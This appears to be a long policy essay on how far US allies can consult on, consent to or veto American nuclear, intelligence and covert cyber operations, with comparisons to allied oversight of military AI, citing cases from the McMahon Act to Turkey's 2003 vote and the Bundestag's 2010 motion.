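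Consensus does conflict with credibility, but the conflict is easy to overstate, because a Dutch refusal would affect a few dozen bombs at most and Russia would still have to worry about American submarines. NATO claims that more decision-makers can strengthen deterrence, because an adversary must reckon with separate decisions in Washington, London and Paris. That works because each of those governments can launch weapons on its own. A government that can only refuse doesn't add to the threat, and Russia can try to frighten it into refusing.

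NATO's public account is more comforting. Its nuclear policy page, updated in May 2026, says that allies keep "political control of all aspects" of NATO's nuclear deterrence "under all circumstances". The page also says that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe. Both statements can be true if political control means that allies agree on NATO's policy, plans and exercises, and that nobody may call a strike a NATO mission without their agreement. But Majnemer's evidence suggests that political control does not let allies stop an American president who has made up his mind.

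### How allies got this much

The McMahon Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Congress relaxed the law in 1954 so that allies could learn enough to train and plan, and went further for Britain in 1958. American law still forbids giving another country a complete nuclear weapon, which is one reason the bombs at Volkel remain in American custody.

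The first American nuclear weapons reached Europe in 1954. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, NATO agreed to keep stocks of American warheads near allied aircraft and missiles, under American guard until the president released them. A congressional committee found in 1960 that the guard was often nominal. Some allies could have launched weapons on their own, particularly from aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. President Kennedy halted new deployments until the weapons were more secure. The committee's findings led to the Permissive Action Link, a lock meant to remove the physical control that some allies had held for a few years beyond what any agreement gave them.

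Britain had a different kind of control over the sixty American Thor missiles that the Royal Air Force operated from 1959 to 1963. A British officer turned one key to launch the missile and an American officer turned another to arm its warhead. Under this dual-key system, neither government could fire without the other. Italy had dual keys only for its Jupiter missiles, and had to rely on the written promise of 1962 for the other American weapons on its soil. Dual keys gave an ally no say in whether the missiles stayed, as Turkey learned after Kennedy secretly promised to remove its Jupiters.

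The most ambitious attempt at joint control was the Multilateral Force, which the United States first proposed in 1960. By 1963 the plan was for the participating countries to jointly own 25 ships armed with 200 Polaris missiles and sail them with mixed crews. A mixed crew served on an American destroyer for about a year and a half as a trial. The Americans hoped to give West Germany a respectable nuclear role so that it wouldn't want bombs of its own. But they meant to keep a veto over firing the missiles, and critics asked what the Europeans would gain by paying for weapons they couldn't use without Washington's consent. West Germany was keen, Britain was lukewarm and France was hostile. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964.

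Consultation cost less and upset fewer people. Under the Athens Guidelines of 1962, the United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons "if time permitted", and the allies accepted that there might be very little time. In 1965 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a committee of defence ministers to look for a better arrangement, and its work led to the creation of the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to consultation that year, after the Americans assured it that they would never give up their veto over the use of their weapons. The two superpowers then drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that it left NATO's arrangements in place.

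### What the Nuclear Planning Group decides

At first only seven countries sat on the group at a time. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* explains that the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, while the others took turns until 1979. Defence ministers usually attend the meetings, but much of the policy work happens beforehand in the High Level Group, a committee of senior officials. The United States chairs that committee, so it has strong influence over what reaches the ministers.

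The group has changed policy, mainly on general rules and on which weapons to keep in Europe. In 1969 it agreed its first guidelines on how NATO might begin to use nuclear weapons, based on a paper by the British and West German defence ministers. Under these guidelines, a limited first use was meant mainly to make the Soviet Union stop, rather than to win the battle. It took the group until 1986 to agree on what to do if the Soviet Union didn't stop.

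The clearest example of influence came in the late 1970s. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, worried publicly that new Soviet missiles aimed at Europe had no NATO counterpart. President Carter's officials at first saw little military need for one. The High Level Group recommended new missiles, and in December 1979 NATO ministers agreed to put 572 of them in Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles. Carter also wanted to repair his standing with the Europeans after cancelling another weapon that he had asked them to support, but he would probably not have sent the missiles if the allies hadn't asked. In 1983 the group agreed to withdraw 1,400 older warheads, which suited European governments facing large protests and took away little that the American army still valued.

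The United States was willing to give Britain joint control, through a dual key, of the new missiles on British soil if Britain bought them. Margaret Thatcher's government declined because it decided that the existing promise of a joint decision was enough.

As far as the public record shows, nobody has ever asked the group to approve a real use of nuclear weapons. It hasn't settled what would happen if the president wanted to use them and an ally objected. After the group met on 18 June 2026, NATO (2026) reported only that ministers had agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear forces and strengthen its "nuclear planning capacity". This was the group's first ministerial statement since 2007. A senior official told the UK Defence Journal that better planning and communications would let allies decide "at the speed of relevance". These improvements might make consultation in a crisis more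 realistic, but they don't make the outcome binding.

### South Korea's group

South Korea has a newer and weaker arrangement. In April 2023 Presidents Biden and Yoon set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments discuss American nuclear plans for the Korean Peninsula. The United States promised to make "every effort to consult" South Korea before any nuclear use there, but not to obtain its consent. South Korea has no American nuclear weapons on its soil to guard, and its aircraft have no role in dropping them, so it cannot withhold delivery. In 2024 the two governments agreed guidelines for combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear operations. This gives South Korea a part in the planning, though the United States could presumably carry out a nuclear strike without South Korea.

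On the other hand, South Korea does not have to share the Americans' attention with thirty other allies. Kristensen and colleagues thought the new group might bring an unparalleled degree of consultation between two countries. South Korea could also bargain with a promise not to build its own bomb. A poll published in 2022 found that 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to build one, and in the 2023 agreement Yoon reaffirmed that it would not.

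Stronger American promises may not settle the matter, however. Majnemer cites research by Lauren Sukin showing that South Koreans with more faith in the American guarantee could be more likely to want their own nuclear weapons. Sukin attributes this to a fear that the United States would use its weapons on their behalf but against their wishes.

### The 2026 talks on more countries

On 2 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was open to extending nuclear sharing to more European countries. AP's *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that both countries had confirmed they were in talks, though Poland denied any plan to host bombs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was telling Europeans to take over their own conventional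 defence and warning that American contributions would shrink if they spent too little. A NATO official told AP that the nuclear talks had nothing to do with cuts in American conventional forces, but the allies nearest to Russia would naturally want something to make up for those cuts.

New storage sites look unlikely for now. The Aviationist points out that vaults take years to build, and in 1997 NATO told Russia that it had no intention of storing nuclear weapons in its newer member states. Artur Kacprzyk, a Polish analyst, told AP about a possible "nuclear sharing light", in which Polish aircraft would qualify to carry American bombs that stayed in other countries. The Polish aircraft would be a reserve in case Russia destroyed the German or Dutch aircraft. Alberque also expects something like this, because it would need no new treaty or stockpile agreement. On his figures, allies with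 no nuclear bombs assigned to their aircraft have bought or plan to buy more than 350 F-35As, so the number of F-35As available for nuclear missions could more than double.

Poland would gain a veto over its own flights and more influence over the planning. But every additional air force that can carry the bombs makes the others easier to replace. If the Dutch refused to fly, the United States could give the bomb to a Polish crew, which would probably be more willing. Wider sharing could therefore make the threat more credible by weakening the veto that Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have now.

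### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear bomb is a single object that people can count, lock in a vault and see being removed. No country has used one in war since 1945. An AI model, by contrast, can run in many places at once, and people may use it millions of times a day.

This difference weakens dual-key control most. Giving a Dutch official half of the digital key to an AI system would resemble the Thor arrangement, but an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied. An American company could keep another copy with no lock on it, and the Dutch would have no simple way to find out. The British only had to look after their keys, but the Dutch would also need a way to check everywhere the model could run.

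Asking allies about each use would also be unworkable for AI that is in constant use, though it might work for a few exceptional operations, such as a large cyber attack. For other uses, such as split-second cyber defence, allies could have a say only in the general rules. An AI planning group could draft these, as the Nuclear Planning Group did for nuclear weapons in 1969. The AI rules would be harder to enforce, because outsiders can't see computing tasks, whereas a Dutch air force officer would know if somebody loaded a nuclear bomb onto his aircraft.

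Majnemer's trade-off applies to some uses of AI and hardly at all to others. If the United States wants Russia to believe that an AI system will answer a cyber attack within minutes, the need for allied consent would weaken the threat. Releasing a new model to the public doesn't depend on a threat, so two weeks of consultation would only delay the decision by two weeks. That delay might matter a great deal to a company with a rival close behind it, but the company can weigh it against the allies' objections.

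The United States also had a reason to offer its allies a role in nuclear planning, and that reason may not apply to AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), American guarantees, including nuclear sharing, were crucial in dissuading allies from building their own bombs during the Cold War. West Germany could plausibly have built one, but few allies could soon build an AI model to match the best American ones, and it isn't clear that the United States would offer much to stop them from trying.

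Some lessons of nuclear sharing do carry over to AI. Allies couldn't take part in nuclear planning until Congress let them learn what the weapons did, and allied officials who know little about a frontier model's abilities will have little useful to say about its use. Written promises to seek their consent helped allies less than controlling something the operation needed, such as a base, and that control helped only until the United States found a substitute. In the imagined attack on the ransomware gang, Dutch intelligence might be the only service that already has a way into the gang's network. The Dutch would then be in roughly the position of the pilots at Volkel. They could refuse to take part, which would stop the attack for as long as the Americans had no other way in.

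## Intelligence sharing and secret operations

A Dutch intelligence service with the only way into a gang's network would have something to trade, and intelligence services trade with each other constantly. The closest intelligence partnership is Five Eyes, made up of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members share secrets with one another that they keep from most of NATO. If any allies have a say over secret American operations, the other four members would be the most likely.

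### What Britain and the United States agreed to share

Five Eyes grew out of wartime codebreaking. Britain and the United States signed its founding agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. The date comes from *UKUSA Agreement Release*, where the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications, published the early papers.

By default the two countries share everything they produce in this field, including intercepted messages, broken codes, translations, and information about how foreign networks are organised. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes the promise to hand all this over "without request and as a matter of routine". A partner can withhold a product, such as the decoded messages of a particular country, only if the other agrees. To withhold a method, it only has to notify the other and describe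 the method well enough to convey its significance. Both rules appear in a draft from November 1945, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), and in the 1956 revision by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, which was released with NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955).

The agreement also gave each country a veto over some of the other's actions. Each needed the other's consent to work with a third country on communications intelligence, and needed it case by case to pass such intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

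Britain could stop American companies from profiting from a British intercept, but it had no such veto over military uses such as finding a bombing target. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) required officials to weigh the military gain against the danger of exposing the source before acting on an intercept. Where practicable, they also had to arrange a reconnaissance flight or some other deception first, so that the enemy would attribute the attack to that. The regulations did not require them to ask the partner who had supplied the intercept.

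### How the other three came in

Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, on terms that Britain and the United States had largely settled. The 1945 draft treated them as neither parties nor third countries. The United States had to consult Britain before making any arrangement with Canadian codebreakers, and needed British approval to make one with Australians or New Zealanders. Canada, Australia and New Zealand all had to promise to follow the existing rules on third countries, distribution and commercial use.

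NSA's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) suggests how much say some allies had. Appendix J set out the general principles for Commonwealth members, and an annexure to it dealt with Australia and New Zealand. The British proposed that certain authorities, whose names are still blacked out, should subscribe only to the annexure and be "advised of the contents" of the appendix. These were probably the Australian and New Zealand authorities, in which case they could consent to one part of the arrangement and were only told about the rest.

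The annexure also gave them weaker protection against being cut off. Their codebreakers worked at a joint centre in Melbourne, where GCHQ controlled technical matters. Melbourne and the NSA were to exchange all material, but in special circumstances either could withhold some at its own discretion. Britain was better protected, since the Americans needed its agreement to exclude a product from the exchange.

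### Originator control

Under Appendix J, Britain needed American consent to give the other three countries an item the United States had produced, and the same rule applied to the United States sharing British items. This is an early example of originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it.

Suppose an Australian station intercepts a call about a ship's cargo and Australia sends a report to the United States. American analysts can read it and brief the president, but they have to ask Australia before they show it to the Dutch. If the Dutch want to show it to the Belgians, they have to ask Australia too. This rule makes governments more willing to share, because they decide who else sees their secrets.

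Originator control gives the supplier a veto, but only over who sees the intelligence. The supplier can also attach a condition on its use, such as a ban on using it to select targets for an air strike, but compliance is much harder to check. An analyst may combine an Australian report with satellite pictures and an American intercept, and Australia can't easily tell afterwards which of them led to the strike.

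The rule can also prevent an ally from sharing what it knows about a secret operation. If the United States tells the Dutch intelligence service about an operation in confidence, the service can't warn another affected country without American permission, and may be unable to tell most Dutch members of parliament.

### Shared reports and separate operations

The partners pool what they collect and much of what they conclude from it, but no partner votes on another's operations. The 1946 appendices let each country fit its codebreaking to "its own needs". Each was to welcome the other's suggestions and try to act on them, and to keep the other informed in detail about which codes it was working on. Neither had to reveal how it had collected the raw messages. This is close to a standing duty to consult about codebreaking, which is more than most allies have, but the agreement covers only communications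 intelligence.

The United States, Britain and Australia took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while Canada and New Zealand stayed out, and all five remained in the intelligence partnership. Canada and New Zealand objected to the invasion but had no vote that could stop the other three. Australia does have a right to approve the capabilities at Pine Gap, but that right comes from its agreement with the United States about the site, and the other members have no equivalent right there.

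A partner that dislikes an operation can argue against it or stop sharing intelligence. The United States has stopped sharing with allies and partners, and they have done the same to the United States.

### New Zealand and Ukraine cut off

In February 1985, New Zealand's Labour government, led by David Lange, refused a visit by the American destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut intelligence sharing, and in 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand.

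New Zealand did not give way. Its parliament wrote the nuclear ban into law in 1987, and the main opposition party later accepted it. Full intelligence cooperation took more than twenty years to return. When an American warship finally visited in 2016, the ban was still in force. New Zealand could hold out because no enemy threatened it and Australia kept cooperating. The cut-off was also incomplete. The journalist Nicky Hager reported in *Secret Power* (1996) that the five agencies went on exchanging intercepts largely as before. American officials also wanted to discourage other allies from copying New Zealand, and may have succeeded.

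Ukraine, a US partner but not a treaty ally, was in a far weaker position. In early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelensky quarreled publicly at the White House, the United States paused both weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing. Ukraine relied on American intelligence to warn of Russian missile attacks and to find targets far behind the front, and no other country could supply as much at short notice. The *Financial Times* reported that the pause also formally barred allies from passing American intelligence to Ukraine. Washington thus used originator control to put pressure on Ukraine by restricting what other governments could give it as well.

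On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed sharing intelligence and supplying weapons. The pressure probably worked, although nobody can separate the effect of losing intelligence from that of losing weapons. Also, Zelensky had already said he was ready to negotiate when the intelligence pause became public. Russia did not accept the ceasefire, so Ukraine's concession to Washington did not bring a truce.

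### British and Dutch limits in 2025

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, killing the people on board. Britain has territories in the region and had long helped the Americans find such boats. According to *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, a CNN report carried by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, Britain usually sent its intelligence to a joint task force in Florida, and the US Coast Guard then stopped the boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs. Britain had agreed to help with arrests, but the United States could now use the same intelligence to kill people.

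Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported for CNN on 11 November that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats because it believed US strikes on them were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The British government never confirmed this. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the government did not comment on intelligence matters (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025), while Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that Downing Street had not denied the report. Canada set a narrower limit, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025): it kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes.

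The strikes continued, and had killed 83 people when Just Security published *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, which dates the British suspension to more than a month earlier. American aircraft and drones could find boats without British help. The suspension gave Britain some protection against having taken part in strikes it considered unlawful. Canada's condition offered less protection, since Canada had to trust the Americans to keep its information from the people choosing targets.

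The Dutch limits were broader and less tied to a single operation. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence agencies said publicly that they were sharing less with the United States, including on Russia. One of them named the politicisation of intelligence and human rights violations as dangers to watch for. The limits probably made Dutch secrets a little safer, but there is no public sign that they changed American policy.

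The British, Colombian and Dutch limits on intelligence sharing gave some Americans an argument. Himes and Castro (2025), two senior House Democrats, cited them in a letter to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. As over Iraq in 2002, some people in Washington agreed with the allies, but this time they were in the minority party and could not make the administration act.

### Who must hear of a covert action

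Britain could object to the boat strikes because the American defence secretary posted videos of them. Many operations stay secret, and American law sets out who must be told about them.

A covert action is an activity meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American government's role. Under a 1991 law, the president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. He must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each house and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. If he gives no advance notice, he must report "in a timely fashion" and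 explain the delay. Members who are told of an action can object but cannot veto it, although Congress can later refuse to fund it.

The law requires a finding to state whether the president expects anyone outside the American government to take a significant part in the action or help pay for it. Congress would therefore learn if the Dutch lent their servers. Senators on the intelligence committee have a right to hear about a covert action in Amsterdam, but nobody has to show the finding to the Dutch government or tell it if the CIA uses Dutch servers without asking.

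The covert action law mostly doesn't cover military hackers like those in the imagined attack on the ransomware gang. It exempts traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress put secret military operations in cyberspace in that category. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after certain sensitive cyber operations, but this rule also doesn't require it to notify allies.

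No American statute appears to create a comparable duty towards allies. The closest was an internal order, Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year. It required American agencies to obtain the consent of countries where they expected a cyber operation to have effects. But it made exceptions for self-defence, military action the president had approved, and other cases in which he thought an exception necessary. An ally could hardly enforce a secret order with exceptions that wide. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with another classified order.

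International law might fill the gap, but governments disagree about what it requires. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that a cyber operation can violate another country's sovereignty. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, said in 2020 that there was too little consistent state practice to show a general ban on such operations in another country without its consent. The American view may therefore allow a cyber operation on a Dutch server without Dutch consent, even though using a Spanish runway requires Spain's consent.

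### Operation Glowing Symphony

Obama's order was still in force in 2016, when US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, planned Operation Glowing Symphony against Islamic State's propaganda. Its hackers obtained passwords to the group's accounts, locked out the people who ran them and deleted the material. Much of that material was on commercial servers far from the war, and the planning covered about 35 countries besides Iraq and Syria.

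Officials in Washington disagreed over whether to tell those countries. The State Department and the CIA wanted to notify them, while the Pentagon maintained that it needed no permission. The main argument for telling allies, according to SC Magazine's *Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret Operation Glowing Symphony*, was that an ally who found out later might stop helping with cyber investigations. The argument against was that each additional government told might leak the operation. Obama's National Security Council intervened and delayed the operation, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*.

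The outcome was a compromise. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the United States notified about fifteen countries and acted in only five or six. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) describes a declassified "Notification Plan" dated 4 November 2016, four days before the order that authorised the operation. Censors removed almost everything except the Israeli and Dutch contacts at the foot of each page, so the Dutch had some part in it, but outsiders cannot tell what. Some allies may have had a more active role. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports that Cyber Command proposed passing some of its targets to coalition partners, who could presumably have declined to attack them.

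The United States seems only to have notified Germany. Cyber Command wiped Islamic State material from a server there, apparently during this operation. According to *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019), the German government heard about it "in some fashion" but nobody asked for its consent, which caused much frustration.

Allied governments had some influence here even though they took no part in the discussions. The officials who argued for notice did so because their own agencies needed foreign help, and their argument seems to have changed who heard about the operation. The argument did not produce a rule, and the question of notice was still open when Trump took office.

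Martelle traces the planning back to at least April 2016, seven months before the order, so lack of time is a poor explanation for not asking Germany. Whatever warning the allies received also doesn't seem to have ruined the operation. Martelle points out that English-language Islamic State activity on Twitter fell sharply around November 2016 and did not recover, although Twitter was also closing the group's accounts in those years.

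### "Defend forward" and allied networks

In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy called "defend forward", under which Cyber Command tries to disrupt hostile hackers close to where they work instead of waiting for them to reach American networks. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, argued that the strategy's most important effects might be on America's allies.

His argument depends partly on definitions. American military doctrine divides cyberspace into blue, the networks that the United States and its partners protect; red, whatever an adversary owns or controls; and gray, everything else. Control means being able to direct a machine to the exclusion of others, and a machine's location doesn't affect its category. If Russian military intelligence controls a server in the Netherlands, that server is red, so an American commander who promised to act only in red space could still act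 against it. The Dutch and the commander may also disagree about whether the Russians control the server or merely have a presence on it.

Smeets acknowledges that American agencies had long entered allied networks to watch adversaries, or passed through them to reach a target. The imagined attack through Amsterdam belongs to this older practice. The new strategy adds disruption on allied machines, and it is meant to be continuous and global. He therefore thinks disputes like the German one will recur. He also warns that Russia could deliberately operate from countries that are friendly with the United States but don't want its military in their networks, so that any American response would start a quarrel between allies.

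An adversary may use a server for only a few days, so it would escape if the United States spent two months in talks with the host country. This is a much better reason for acting without consent than anyone had in 2016, but allies could still agree on the rules beforehand.

Allied reactions have been mixed. Chatham House reported that the head of France's cyber command was concerned about "relatively aggressive" American operations, and HCSS's *NATO allies' offensive cyber policy* found that the American strategy had divided NATO members that had previously held similar views. Most of them spent only a few million a year on their cyber commands, too little to run effective operations of their own. Later, CyberScoop described Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada as moving towards the American approach. Allies that run similar operations themselves may object less. Some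 allies have also invited Cyber Command teams to search their government networks for intruders, which the teams can do only if the host gives them access.

### AI that an ally cannot see

An ally can't object to an operation it doesn't know about, and secret uses of AI may be harder to discover than most operations. If the NSA used an AI system in Maryland to read intercepts and choose targets for a cyber attack, nobody abroad would see anything.

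Britain might have some right to know about an American AI that breaks codes. Such an AI would count as a method under the 1946 rules. If those rules still apply, the United States could withhold it but would have to tell Britain that it was withholding something important. The current terms are secret, and the old ones allow either side to end the agreement on notice. The Netherlands, as a third country, can't claim even this limited right.

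An ally has a better chance of finding out about a secret operation that uses something the ally controls. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used its access to Danish internet cables to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. Danish intelligence had discovered this years earlier in an internal review of the search terms the Americans were using. The Danes could check because the system was in Denmark. Dutch investigators might likewise find traces of an attack on the rented servers near Amsterdam, but they could blame a criminal gang if the American system imitated one well enough.

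Britain could stop sending reports about drug boats once it saw how the Americans were using them. But if an American agency had already trained an AI system on years of British reports, the system would keep what it had learned even if Britain withheld new ones. Originator control, which covers who may read a report, was not designed for a model trained on thousands of them.

Allies sometimes find out about secret operations later and object then. Germany couldn't protest American monitoring of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone until documents leaked by Snowden led to its exposure in 2013. President Obama then promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose. This was a real concession, though German officials couldn't verify that the United States was honoring it. Fear of a similar leak may restrain an American official considering a secret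 use of AI that allies would hate, but an official confident that nobody will find out has much less reason to care what allies would think.

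## A government's consent and its citizens' consent

Notification, consultation and consent all take place between governments, so a government can have a say while its voters have none. When Angela Merkel learned that the Americans had monitored her phone, she could complain directly to President Obama, while a German voter could complain only to a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament. If the Dutch prime minister secretly agreed to the imagined attack through Amsterdam, the United States would have the Dutch government's consent, but Dutch voters would have consented only in the sense that they helped elect the parliament that keeps him in office.

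### From the voter to the president

Suppose NATO had a committee on military AI, modelled on the Nuclear Planning Group, and the Americans brought the Amsterdam operation to it. The voter's wishes would have to pass through four links to reach the president.

| Link | What she can observe | Whom she can help to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Voter to parliament | Speeches, motions and most votes | Members of parliament, at the next election |
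| Parliament to cabinet | Public answers to questions, but not secret briefings | Ministers, if parliament withdraws its confidence |
| Cabinet to NATO committee | An agreed statement after the meeting | The Dutch minister, but no other country's |
| NATO committee to president | The operation itself, if it becomes public | Nobody, since only Americans can remove a president |

The third link is the hardest for outsiders to judge. A Dutch minister can tell voters that he argued against the operation for hours, and they have no record of the meeting to check.

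Even the second link can fail for a while. In October 2013 the Dutch interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, said on television that the NSA had collected data on 1.8 million phone calls in the Netherlands. Within weeks he learned that the Dutch services had collected the data and passed it to the Americans. He corrected himself publicly only in February 2014, when a lawsuit was about to reveal this, and then survived a vote of no confidence. Parliament did hold him to account, but only because Edward Snowden's leaks had raised the matter.

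Born and Hänggi (2005), in *The Use of Force under International Auspices*, call the general problem a "double democratic deficit". At home, many parliaments have little power over how their governments use force. Abroad, governments decide together in bodies that no parliament oversees. The two researchers, who worked at a Geneva centre for the democratic control of armed forces, compared 16 members of NATO or the European Union. In eight of them, including Germany and the Netherlands, parliament had to approve a peace operation before troops left. In the other eight, including Britain, France and Canada, it did not. (Spain was in the second group but changed its law later that year.)

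A right to vote also does little for legislators who lack the staff or the will to question what ministers tell them. The Norwegian defence committee had one staff member, while the US Senate's had fifty. Legislators from the governing parties may hesitate to vote against a mission because the vote also tests whether the government still has a majority.

Born and Hänggi found no single moment in NATO's decision-making at which a parliament could say yes or no. Before and during the Kosovo war of 1999, governments made separate decisions about whether to intervene, what would trigger an attack, who would contribute what and who would choose the targets. NATO's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, can only discuss such decisions. The alliance can also weaken a parliament's powers at home. Until 2003, Hungary's constitution required two-thirds of parliament to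 approve sending troops abroad. That year, after pressure from NATO, Hungary let the government decide alone on NATO operations.

All this concerns soldiers, whose deployment is hard to hide. A parliament that struggles to control a peacekeeping mission would probably have much more trouble controlling an AI system that only a few agencies know about.

### How a parliament can help its government bargain

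Parliamentary control can help a government negotiate with Washington, even though it can look like a burden. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other at the first, and each has to win approval at home at the second. He calls this approval ratification, but it needn't be a formal vote. Ratification also fails if trade unions wreck a deal by refusing to cooperate with it. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

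Suppose the United States wants to run secret operations through Dutch servers on as many days a year as possible, but would accept as few as ten. The Dutch cabinet would allow up to a hundred days, and parliament only thirty. If the cabinet can agree alone, the deal will fall between ten and a hundred days. If parliament must approve it, the deal will fall between ten and thirty, and the Dutch minister can truthfully say that parliament would reject anything higher. But if parliament would allow only five days, no deal is possible. A smaller win-set, the range of deals that would be approved at home, therefore gets a government better terms but makes the talks more likely to fail.

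American negotiators use this argument themselves. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The argument works only if the other side believes the legislature might refuse. A prime minister with a large and obedient majority can hardly use it, and neither can one who has agreed to keep the matter secret from parliament.

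Governments can also use foreign pressure against opponents at home. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to spend more to stimulate growth. He acted reluctant, but Putnam's research suggests that he privately favoured the policy and "let himself be pushed", because he could not easily have got it past his finance ministry and coalition partners. A Dutch minister who wants closer cooperation with American AI companies could likewise tell parliament that Washington insists on it. Voters would then struggle to tell whether their government had given in or got what it wanted.

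### Turkey, March 2003

Turkey's parliament voted on 1 March 2003 on whether to let 62,000 American troops use the country to invade Iraq from the north. The government had agreed terms that included $6 billion in aid, part of which Turkey could have used to support $24 billion in loan guarantees. Cagaptay (2003), in *An Accident on the Road to U.S.-Turkish Cooperation in Iraq*, reports that 264 members voted in favour, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The motion needed a majority of the 533 members present, or 267 votes, so it failed by three.

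The governing party, the AKP, held 363 of the 550 seats, enough to carry the motion easily if its members had voted together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, the party allowed a free vote and 99 of its members voted against. So did three ministers, although the cabinet had sent the motion to parliament unanimously. Some of the rebels objected to a war on fellow Muslims, and others feared that it would produce an independent Kurdish state in Iraq. The speaker of parliament may have wanted to weaken his rivals in the party. The president thought the deployment would be unconstitutional without a further UN resolution, and the powerful military stayed silent until after the vote.

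Turkish public opinion was overwhelmingly against the deployment. Whatever their own reasons, the members of parliament produced the result most citizens wanted, against the wishes of the party leadership and an ally offering billions. Citizens rarely come closer to having a veto over an American military plan. The Americans had to send a division round to Kuwait instead.

The United States withdrew the $6 billion offer after Turkey's parliament failed to reconsider, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US gets overfly rights, but fears Turk invasion in N. Iraq*. On 20 March parliament did let American warplanes cross Turkish airspace, by 332 votes to 202 according to RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster. Congress then approved a smaller package of $1 billion, which Turkey could have used to obtain $8.5 billion in loans, but Turkey never drew on it.

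In Putnam's terms, Turkey's win-set was small. That probably helped its negotiators get such a large offer, but the win-set proved too small for the deal they made. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks a promise because it can't deliver the votes. He adds that outsiders may struggle to tell this from a deliberate breach. The two are hard to separate in Turkey's case, because the party's leaders backed the motion but hardly campaigned for it. RFE/RL reported that the prime minister, Abdullah Gül, and the party's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, both called the result a "fully democratic vote". That description was accurate, and it made the refusal easier to explain to Washington.

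Spain's cabinet refused to let the United States use its bases in 2026, and a later cabinet could reverse that decision. In Turkey, the United States would have had to persuade parliament.

### The Bundestag and the bombs

Seven years later, the German parliament tried to have American nuclear weapons that were already in the country removed. In March 2010, the governing parties joined the Social Democrats and the Greens in proposing a motion, which the Bundestag adopted on 26 March, according to the peace campaign Neue Entspannungspolitik. *Deutschland muss deutliche Zeichen für eine Welt frei von Atomwaffen setzen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2010) called on the government to press NATO and the United States "mit Nachdruck" (emphatically) for the weapons' withdrawal.

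The foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, had campaigned for this himself. The Deutscher Bundestag's *35. Sitzung* (2010) records him telling members that the government regarded the motion as a mandate and an obligation. He added that Germany would of course decide on withdrawal only within the alliance and together with its allies. Members therefore knew they were asking their government to argue for withdrawal, with no promise that it would happen.

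*Germany and its American Nukes* (Hecht, 2012) reports that Westerwelle had the support of the foreign ministers of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. But NATO's members decided otherwise, and the bombs stayed. At Lisbon in November 2010 the allies declared that "as long as nuclear weapons exist, NATO will remain a nuclear alliance". At Chicago in May 2012 they agreed to look for ways to involve as many allies as possible in nuclear sharing.

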